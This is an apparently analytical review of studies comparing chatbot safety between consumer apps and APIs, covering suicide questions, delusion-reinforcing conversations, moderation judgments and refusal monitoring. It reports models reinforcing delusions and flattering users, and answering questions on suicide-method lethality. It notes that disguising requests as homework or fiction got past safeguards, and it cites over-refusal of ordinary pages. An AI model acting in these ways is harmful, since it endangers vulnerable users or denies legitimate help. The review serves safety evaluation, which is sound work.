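ChatGPT applies extra limits to users it estimates are under 18. OpenAI bases the estimate on signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used and the age the user gave. The limits also apply when the estimate is uncertain or the information is incomplete, but adults can lift them by verifying their age. Meta also estimates age from users' behaviour, while Anthropic admits only adults and asks for proof of age if an account seems to belong to a minor. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13,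 with added content filters.

These estimates create a problem for researchers who open a new account to avoid the effects of memory. A new account gives ChatGPT little evidence of the user's age, so ChatGPT may apply the teenage protections. This could be another reason ChatGPT's app did better than its API in the McGill audit. An adult who had used the same app for years might have received less protection.

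### Logged-in users compared with an API

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much answers from real accounts differ from answers through an API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly through APIs to the models the participants were using, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1.

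Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. On all nine, the answers to the logged-in users were more varied than the API answers. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla in 93 per cent of the API answers but in 35 per cent of the answers to the logged-in users. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks, two on medical knowledge and two on ethics. On the medical questions, users again received a wider range of answers, including some that never appeared through the API. Wang and colleagues chose these questions because the API's answers to them already varied, so the result doesn't show how often personalisation would change a typical benchmark answer.

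They attribute the differences to personalisation, which is plausible but hard to establish from this comparison alone, because the apps also had their own system prompts and perhaps different sampling settings. A system prompt shared by all users would tend to shift all the answers in the same direction, so it explains the greater variety less well than memory does. A higher temperature in the app could also explain it.

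A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers stayed with the API and simulated the personalisation themselves, putting either a past conversation or a short profile of an invented user before each of 514 knowledge questions. They repeated this for ten simulated users. The scores varied more than when they simply reran the questions, and Gemini always scored lower with the added text than without it.

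| Questions on which at least one simulated user got an answer absent from ten ordinary API runs | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| With a past conversation | 23% | 25% |
| With a user profile | 13% | 22% |

The spread in scores was comparable to the 3.7 percentage points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, where only 0.6 points separated the top two, so a modest difference between two versions of a model could disappear or reverse for some users. However, the simulated profiles were imperfect stand-ins for real users, and on the recommendation questions they tended to produce even more variety than the real accounts did.

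None of the 13 prompts asked for dangerous help or described a crisis, so the study can't show how much personalisation changes safety. Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks and ask companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users. Safety tests could use such profiles to include the kind of history a vulnerable user brings to the app.

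## Experiments that put the same questions to the app and the API

In April 2024, Aaron Gordon of Proof News, an investigative news site, asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through Anthropic's API, Claude declined to take a view and said there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". In the chat app, it emphatically rejected the idea. Gordon found a similar difference when he asked whether electric or petrol cars are better for the environment.

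Gordon also tried a sample question from Anthropic's prompt library, in which a journalist with evidence of corruption asks whether to accept a bribe. The API's answer didn't recommend either choice. Anthropic updated the API while he was writing his article, and the new version recommended against the bribe. He therefore found differences both between access routes and over time. Some AI companies had dismissed the site's earlier findings about false election information because its reporters used APIs. Anthropic and Meta had told the site that their chatbots' election safeguards didn't extend to their APIs.

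Gordon quoted single answers, so chance may explain some of what he saw. Researchers have since made the same comparison with repeated questions and long conversations.

### Questions about suicide

The largest of these experiments is reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* by Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026). In February and March 2026, they asked five products 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times through the app and 100 times through an API, and collected 30,000 answers. The questions ranged from national statistics to requests for advice and questions about how lethal particular methods are. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. A script typed the questions into the apps, with memory switched off where possible. The API requests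 contained no system prompt.

GPT-4o mini then labelled each answer direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, and nondirect if it refused, changed the subject or offered only a general safety message. The model's labels matched those of human raters for 289 of 300 answers.

The APIs gave direct answers 77.4 per cent of the time and the apps 62.2 per cent. For very-high-risk questions, the figures were 24.8 per cent for the APIs and 4.6 per cent for the apps. Results varied widely between products, as the table shows. The table's figures for individual products come from adding up the published counts for each question.

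| Product | Direct answers, all questions: API | App | Direct answers, very high risk: API | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 62.5% | 1 of 600 | 35 of 600 |
| Claude | 87.5% | 68.8% | 289 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Grok | 81.7% | 47.3% | 258 of 600 | 16 of 600 |
| Gemini | 71.0% | 76.7% | 95 of 600 | 86 of 600 |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.0% | 55.5% | 100 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| All five | 77.4% | 62.2% | 743 of 3,000 | 138 of 3,000 |

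Gemini is the exception overall, giving more direct answers in the app than through the API. For the riskiest questions, the exception is ChatGPT, though its counts are small in both the app and the API.

Asking each question 100 times gives precise results for these questions, but only six are in the very-high-risk group. Three of those six got a direct answer just three times in 3,000 attempts, so the other three produced nearly all of the gap between 24.8 and 4.6 per cent. Gemini's reversal also depends on a few questions. Three questions about methods account for 186 extra direct answers in its app, more than the app's total surplus of 170. Gemini could easily have shown the usual pattern with a different set of 30 questions.

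### An odds ratio of 0.09

Cantor and colleagues summarise the difference between the routes as an odds ratio of 0.09. Readers could take this to mean that the apps gave 91 per cent fewer direct answers, but the real reduction was about a fifth. The odds are the number of direct answers divided by the number of other answers. In the raw totals, the apps gave 9,325 direct answers and 5,675 others, and the APIs gave 11,609 and 3,391. The odds ratio is therefore

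(9,325 / 5,675) / (11,609 / 3,391) = 0.48

The 0.09 comes from a regression, which has roughly this form:

log odds of a direct answer = constant + chatbot + access route + risk level + uⱼ

The last term, uⱼ, gives each question j its own starting level, because chatbots answer some questions far more readily than others. The regression therefore compares the app and the API for the same chatbot and question, while the raw calculation pools all the questions.

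These two methods can give very different ratios even when both are applied correctly. Suppose an API answers an easy question directly 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time, while the app does so 90 and 1 per cent of the time. The odds ratio, app to API, is 0.09 for each question. Across both questions, however, the API answers directly 54.5 per cent of the time and the app 45.5 per cent, so the odds ratio is 0.70.

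The real data have the same feature, since the chatbots almost always answered many of the questions and almost never answered a few others. Comparing the routes within each question, but ignoring which chatbot answered, gives an odds ratio of about 0.12. Differences between the chatbots probably explain most of the remaining gap between that and 0.09.

The regression result is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to how many answers a user would see change. The regression also assumes that moving from the API to the app has the same effect for every chatbot and question. That assumption clearly fails for Gemini, and a second regression by Cantor and colleagues, which lets the effect vary by chatbot, confirms this.

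### Direct answers that help

A direct answer can be safe. If someone writes that they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a reply that urges them to call a crisis line counts as direct. Nondirect replies include an apology followed by a link to a directory, or a report of a failed search. In one of the article's examples, a chatbot opens with "Aw, shoot!" and explains that it found nothing.

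How a reader scores nondirect answers matters most for Grok. Two of the questions ask what someone with suicidal thoughts should do. Grok answered them directly in all 200 attempts through the API but never in the app. If a reader treats every nondirect answer as safe, Grok's app gets a perfect safety score on these questions, though it may have been least useful to the people who most needed help. Four of the 30 questions plainly ask for this kind of help, and they account for about an eighth of the total gap between apps and APIs.

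Cantor and colleagues recognise the problem and locate the main safety concern in the questions about the lethality of methods. The APIs answered those questions directly 47.7 per cent of the time and the apps 23.9 per cent, so a large gap remains. They didn't rate how harmful the direct answers were, but they counted how many direct answers to the high-risk and very-high-risk questions mentioned a crisis service or a mental health professional. The share was 73.9 per cent in the apps and 64.4 per cent through the APIs.

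### Conversations about delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Long conversations can show how a chatbot behaves when someone gradually loses touch with reality, which single questions can't. The study ran each of 14 opening messages with both models, through both the app and the API. In one opening, a person who has slept for two hours believes that the lifts in their building are responding to their thoughts. In another, someone suspects that officials are staging the release of information about UFOs.

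Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. To test the app, student assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand, using paid accounts and temporary chats. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average total strength per reply.

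| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but with 14 conversations per condition, the difference in harmful behaviour could easily be due to chance. Its lower score for helpful behaviour in the app is more suggestive of a real difference.

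The apparent progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore depends on the access route. Harmful behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, fell by 85 per cent through the API and by 69 per cent in the app. Helpful behaviour, such as pushing back and pointing people towards help, rose about seventeenfold through the API but by only about a third in the app, which could be due to chance. A researcher who used only the API would have reported a clear gain in helpfulness that the app results don't support.

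The length of the test also affects the results. In the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. Their averages were almost equal. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look better on this measure, although a person whose delusion is deepening probably needs the suggestion more at the end. The gap between GPT-4o in the app and through the API also shrank over the conversation, and by about turn 15 the levels of delusion reinforcement and escalation had converged.

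ChatGPT's router, which could pass emotional messages from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in autumn 2025, may explain part of GPT-4o's better behaviour in the app. If GPT-5 had written half of the replies, and each model had behaved as it did through the API, the average scores would have been 7.3 for harmful behaviour and 2.7 for helpful behaviour. The actual scores were 7.4 and 2.4. This calculation is rough, and a different system prompt could have produced similar scores, but the result is consistent with the app's "GPT-4o" being a mixture of models.

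The replies were hard to grade, and the correlation between the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 also graded the replies, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same main pattern whichever grader they used. The largest differences in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones.

### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

The opening messages came from SpiralBench, an automated test created by Sam Paech, a coauthor of the study. Paech ran it on GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, soon after the model's launch. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own API tests from early October. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader.

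In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed, although the human graders' October scores showed only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two rounds. A change in the simulated user or the grading is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's shift, since it should have affected both models.

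The GPT-5 model that Kirgis and colleagues tested had probably changed, although they conclude that behaviour can change dramatically "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same". They accessed GPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which according to OpenAI pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT. On 3 October, OpenAI released the GPT-5 Instant update that did much better in the company's own tests on delusions and psychosis. The study's timeline of ChatGPT's development in 2025 leaves out this update.

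| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-August | Paech runs SpiralBench on GPT-5 through the API |
| 15 August | Date of the GPT-5 Instant version that OpenAI later used as its baseline |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant |
| Early October | Kirgis and colleagues run their API conversations |

The match isn't certain, because "early October" could include the first two days of the month, and the update can't explain the reversal if the API conversations took place then. If they took place after 3 October, the reversal is what one would expect from an alias that had moved to a new model, and is good evidence that the update worked.

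The update could also have affected the comparison between the app and the API. Copying 20 messages by hand takes much longer than running a script. If the assistants held some of the GPT-5 app conversations before 3 October and the API conversations were run after that date, the app would look worse because it was serving an older model.

### Answers to sensitive statements

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) also collected their data for *Dual Standards* in October 2025. They put 100 statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the app and the API and compared the answers in pairs. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs. Some were neutral questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, and others were openly hateful.

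The study's headline figures give the share of pairs in which one judge, GPT-4o, considered a route's answer the more moderated of the two. This was 18 per cent for both apps, 9 per cent for Gemini's API and 13 per cent for ChatGPT's. The study presents these as the share of answers moderated, but they leave out the 66 Gemini pairs and 56 ChatGPT pairs in which GPT-4o found both answers equally moderated. Moderation was therefore much more common than they suggest.

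The other judges saw very different gaps. Each column in the table counts pairs out of 100.

| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers, together | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All the judges leaned the same way, which is some evidence of a difference. But the human results showed almost none, and chance could explain both those results and GPT-4o's. Only Claude Haiku found a large gap. The judges also disagreed about individual pairs. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers was 0.18 for Gemini and 0.15 for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku's was 0.24 for Gemini and 0.04 for ChatGPT.

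Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that labelled each answer separately. For ChatGPT, it marked 86 per cent of the app's answers as moderated and 26 per cent of the API's. For Gemini, the API had the higher rate, at 89 per cent compared with 78 per cent for the app. Answer length may have influenced the labels. ChatGPT's app wrote answers about twice as long as its API did, while Gemini's API wrote longer answers than its app. In both cases, the route with longer answers had the higher moderation rate, perhaps because a longer answer has more room for warnings and qualifications.

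The experiment had no harmless statements for comparison, so it can't show whether the apps were more careful with sensitive subjects or just more careful in general. It also collected only one answer per statement on each route, so it can't measure ordinary variation between runs. Both routes used the same wording, but the opening line, which told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements, went into the system prompt in the API and into the user's message in the app.

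### Web search and multiple-choice tests

In their study of ChatGPT, Encarnación and colleagues varied web search as well as whether they used the app or the API, and showed that one setting can reverse the difference between an app and an API. Their questions came from two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes, for instance by asking which of two people did something wrong when the text doesn't say. SafetyBench asks questions about safety topics such as offensive language, each with a fixed correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

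| Benchmark | Web search | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the app when search was off and lower when it was on. Search reduced accuracy everywhere, but on SafetyBench it lowered the API's score by almost eight points and the app's by only 1.5. A researcher who compared the API without search to the app with search would have found a gap of about four points and might have blamed the app's system prompt or filters.

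The app and the API evidently searched differently, as only about 4 per cent of the web pages they cited were cited by both. On SafetyBench, the API cited at least one source in 74 per cent of its answers and the app in 61 per cent. If the pages tended to mislead the model, the API's greater use of them could explain why its accuracy fell further than the app's.

These differences involve few answers. Without search, the SafetyBench gap of 2.6 points is about 16 of 609 answers. Encarnación and colleagues couldn't match 32 SafetyBench answers to any of the options, so they assigned each one an option at random, following the benchmark's rules. If most of those answers came from one condition, they could have noticeably changed the gap. Another of the study's odds ratios, 0.53, is also easy to misread. Encarnación and colleagues use it to describe the app's answers without search as "roughly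 half as likely" to be correct, but accuracy was 85.9 per cent in the app and 88.5 per cent through the API.

Answering SafetyBench questions correctly is also different from behaving safely. A model can recognise an offensive remark in a multiple-choice test and still write one when a user asks for it.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) is broader, covering nine benchmarks and seven systems. Every system had lower average accuracy in the app than through the API, and the mean gap was 3.4 percentage points. For comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. The two averages are calculated differently, because the 4.5 ignores which version did better, while gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in the 3.4. They still suggest that switching between the app and the API can affect accuracy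 nearly as much as switching versions.

Testing through the app instead of the API can also change which model appears better. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4 to 87.3 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. In the app, Haiku scored 89.0 per cent, slightly ahead of Sonnet. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3 Instant also switched order on BBQ. Across the seven systems, the correlation between the API and app rankings was only 0.52.

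### Hostility in personality questionnaires

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (November 2026) had language models complete psychological questionnaires in Russian. The models gave less hostile answers through the API than in the apps. This surprised the researchers, who had expected stricter safety limits in the apps.

Fifteen volunteers collected the app answers by pasting the questionnaires into their own accounts. The apps had memory functions, so the volunteers' earlier conversations may have affected the answers. The prompts also differed slightly. The API models were told to give the first answer that came to mind, while the app models were told to give an accurate answer that matched their "state". Because of these differences, the result is weak evidence about the apps' safety layers.

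### Why the results point in different directions

The table brings the main comparisons together.

| Study | What the researchers measured | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor and colleagues | Direct answers about suicide, five products | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| Cantor and colleagues | The same, Gemini only | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviour per reply, GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
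| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviour per reply, GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Pairs in which GPT-4o judged this route more moderated, Gemini | 9% | 18% |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | The same, ChatGPT | 13% | 18% |
| Encarnación and colleagues | Correct answers on SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Encarnación and colleagues | Correct answers on SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |
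| *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | 3.4 points higher | 3.4 points lower |
| Fedorinina and colleagues | Hostility in questionnaires | Lower | Higher |

Some of the results only seem to disagree, because the researchers measured different things. An app that adds caution will give fewer direct answers about suicide, which looks like a gain in safety. The same caution could make the model avoid a correct but uncomfortable option on a multiple-choice test, and the lower score would look like a loss of quality.

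The model's behaviour also limits how much the app's other layers can improve it. GPT-4o encouraged delusions so often through the API that almost any extra instruction, or an occasional switch to GPT-5, would have improved it. GPT-5 had much less room to improve, and an app prompt that asked for a warm or engaging tone could have made it slightly worse. This would explain why the same app seemed to help one model and not the other, though Kirgis and colleagues could not test this.

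APIs have their own safeguards, which can narrow or reverse the gap. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as a third AI judge, but it blocked every attempt through the API for safety reasons. Such a filter could have caused Gemini's reversal in the suicide study, but Cantor and colleagues ran a check that ruled out the API's default safety filter. Web search in the app or a different Gemini model could still explain the reversal.

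A filter, rather than the model itself, may also explain ChatGPT's reversal on the riskiest suicide questions. Cantor and colleagues reached GPT-5.3 through Microsoft's Azure, which filters text about self-harm by default. A filter that checked only the questions is unlikely to explain the reversal, because they also reached Grok through Azure, and it answered some of the same questions directly nearly every time. But Azure may have applied different filters to the two models, or GPT-5.3 itself may have refused.

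### Whether both routes used the same model

These comparisons can isolate the app's extra layers only if the app and the API use the same model. None of the five studies with named authors independently confirmed that it was the same.

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to addressing the problem. They chose two aliases that OpenAI described as pointing to ChatGPT's current models, and they acknowledge that they relied on that description. They also list ways the app and the API could still differ, including extra training, tools, filters and compressed weights. Encarnación and colleagues chose a similar alias, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, and used the app without logging in. GPT-5.3 Instant was the app's default model at the time, but in the McGill audit, the smaller GPT-5.3-mini gave most of the app's answers.

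Cantor and colleagues name one model for each product but report no test of what the apps were running. They checked some of Claude's answers from Amazon's cloud service against Anthropic's own API, but comparing two APIs can't establish which model Claude's app was using. The lack of an app test is a particular concern for Meta, whose app Steel and colleagues couldn't match to any model.

In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" also covered a faster model than the one in the API. Lipphardt and colleagues may therefore have compared two models as well as the app and the API, which could help explain why the app's answers were twice as long.

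The questionnaire study has the clearest mismatch. Fedorinina and colleagues say they compared the same seven models, but two that the volunteers used in apps, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Max, aren't in the study's list of API models.

Cantor and colleagues attribute much of the chatbots' caution about suicide to controls in the apps and warn that programs built on the APIs may lack that caution. The warning holds whatever the cause, because developers get the API's behaviour. The explanation is less certain because, although Claude's drop from 289 direct answers to none is far too large for chance, a system prompt, a filter or a different model in the app could each have produced it.

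## What studies across versions actually measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early comparison of model versions, used the API rather than the ChatGPT app, so it didn't test the app's system prompt or filters. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 per cent. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the model had changed.

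### Harmful answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which found GPT-5 more dangerous than GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53 per cent) and GPT-4o to 52 (43 per cent).

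The press treated this as a finding about the app. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) said the claim was about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* called GPT-5 OpenAI's "latest upgrade to ChatGPT".

OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested the API and not ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards. The objection is fair for claims about what ChatGPT's users saw, but the comparison between the models still holds because both were tested without the app's safeguards. The app would reverse the ranking only if it stopped a larger share of GPT-5's harmful answers than of GPT-4o's. If it stopped half of each, GPT-5 would still give users harmful answers to 26 per cent of the prompts, and GPT-4o to 22 per cent. In the delusion experiment by Kirgis and colleagues,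 the app helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-5, and the same pattern here would widen the gap CCDH found.

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of the app itself. In September 2025, researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5. They reported the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI, including fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. Sometimes they had to add that the request was for a presentation. The test shows that the app's safeguards could fail, but it doesn't measure how often.

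A more serious problem for the comparison is that it is unclear which GPT-5 model CCDH tested. If CCDH used the model called "GPT-5" in the API, it compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model, which answered only some of the messages in ChatGPT.

The 9-percentage-point difference between the models could also be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 22 points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, two equally dangerous models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p ≈ 0.16).

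The samples aren't really independent, though, because both models received the same prompts. The right test is a paired one, which ignores prompts on which the models had the same result. Let b be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and c the number on which only GPT-4o did. The totals give

b − c = 63 − 52 = 11

but they don't give b or c. If b is 11 and c is 0, GPT-5 was never safer on any prompt and p is about 0.001. If b is 31 and c is 20, p is about 0.16 again. Settling this requires the results for each prompt.

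CCDH's definition of harm may also count against GPT-5. CCDH classes an answer as harmful if it contains information that could enable the behaviour, even if it comes with a warning. GPT-4o was more likely to refuse outright, while OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, an approach it calls safe completion. An answer that describes extreme diets while explaining their dangers could count as harmful. That standard is defensible when the user is a vulnerable teenager, but some of the 9 points may reflect a change in how the model answers.

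CCDH's other finding is much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation 99 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o did so 9 per cent of the time. However, an offer to continue can be harmless or even useful, as when a chatbot offers to help someone find a counsellor.

### CCDH's results from 2025 and 2026

CCDH has published several figures that look as if they belong to one series.

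| Published | What CCDH tested | Access route | Prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | API | 60, each sent 20 times | 53% |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | API | 120 | 43% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | API | 120 | 53% |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT, accounts of 13-year-olds | App | 120 | 41% |

GPT-4o's results differed by 10 points between August and October, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The change in prompts probably explains much of that difference, since CCDH used twice as many in the second test. Comparing GPT-4o's August result with GPT-5's October result would have shown no difference.

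The August study used both ChatGPT accounts and the API. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the accounts were for three invented 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed; Sophie, who wanted to lose weight; and Brad, who was interested in alcohol and drugs. The alarming examples, including a suicide plan within 65 minutes, come from these conversations. For the statistics, the researchers repeated the prompts through the API, which produced the 1,200 responses behind the 53 per cent. An API request has no account with a date of birth, so that figure can't show how ChatGPT treated children's accounts.

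The November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*, tests such accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes four, in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, each linked to a parent's account. The 41 per cent is 12 points below GPT-5's 53 per cent from the year before, but this doesn't establish that ChatGPT had become safer. The access route had changed, the app had protections for teenagers, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 several times. Even with identical prompts, the difference couldn't be attributed to any one of these.

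The report's most prominent figure is the rise in the harmful share to 82 per cent after what Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) calls "simple bypass techniques". The researchers took the prompts that had received safe answers, about 71 of the 120, and disguised them, for example as homework or fiction. About 49 of the 71 then produced harmful answers. Some might have done so on a second attempt without any disguise, and resending the original prompts would have shown how many. The disguises probably account for most of the increase, but the 82 per cent also includes any effect of asking again.

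The report also measured ChatGPT's alerts to parents, a layer that no API test can reach. The Irish parent's account received two alerts and the British parent's account received one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none. With one account per country, the differences between countries mean very little.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts tested in the app before and after the launch. The institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play but that some other protections got worse with the new mode. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended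 how it links parents' accounts.

This design works well for testing whether teenagers got a safer product, but less well for judging the teen mode by itself, because OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's models that August. If the first round came before those updates, a new model could have caused some of the deterioration.

### Wikipedia pages every two weeks

Most cross-version studies test models on only two or three dates, so they can easily miss a temporary change. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues, such as gun policy and abortion, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. The system sends each page to a model with the words "repeat after me" and records whether the model repeats it. The researchers fixed the version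 of every page, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

AI Watchman keeps separate records for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and OpenAI's moderation service, which scores the pages directly. The table shows the results for summer 2025. The last column counts pages that the system flagged on some dates but not on others.

| Series | Pages flagged | Pages on sensitive Chinese topics flagged | Pages with inconsistent results |
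|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

Dai and colleagues take the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirmation that GPT-5 refuses less, as OpenAI had announced. But 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2 per cent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are almost the same:

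GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

Length may not always have been the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying it was too long and sensitive, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages. Still, most of the apparent change is in refusals that cited length, which has nothing to do with safety.

GPT-5 also more often avoided a task without openly refusing it, for example by offering a summary or leaving out the graphic parts. AI Watchman doesn't count these answers as refusals. It finds refusals by searching for set phrases, and the researchers needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5, so the comparison changed both the model and the phrases used to detect refusals.

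The results also combine the model with the API's filters. GPT-5's refusals include error messages about access limited "for safety reasons", and DeepSeek's include "Content Exists Risk", both of which come from software outside the model. DeepSeek's results are very consistent, as one would expect if a filter made most of the decisions, since a model that samples its answers would vary more.

The most interesting findings are sudden changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent about a week later. Each topic has only about ten pages, so GPT-5's 20 per cent was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

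Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" explicitly 88 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. Either the model had become stricter since then, or it happened not to refuse in the single regular test of that page.

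The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems reasonable. They had no similar set of 100 repetitions from before the increase, so they can't tell how large it was. They speculate that a Texas bill on abortion medication, which passed on 3 September, may have contributed. The timing is weak evidence for this because each round of tests took about ten days. A new snapshot, a stricter API filter or a change to hidden instructions could each have had the same effect.

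### A reconstruction of ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues also tried to show what ChatGPT's users would have experienced. They combined OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and with GPT-5 from August. Their "emulated ChatGPT" flagged a page if either the service or the model did. Refusals fell substantially in August, when the researchers switched models.

The moderation service may not match ChatGPT's own filters, which can use other classifiers and thresholds. The service flagged a biographical page for describing the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of its flags, many of which were on historical or news content. If ChatGPT blocked everything the service flags, users would struggle to get help with ordinary history homework.

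The reconstruction also lacks the app's fast model, router and system prompt. It shows what two of OpenAI's developer services would have done together, and it can't establish that ChatGPT's refusals fell in August.

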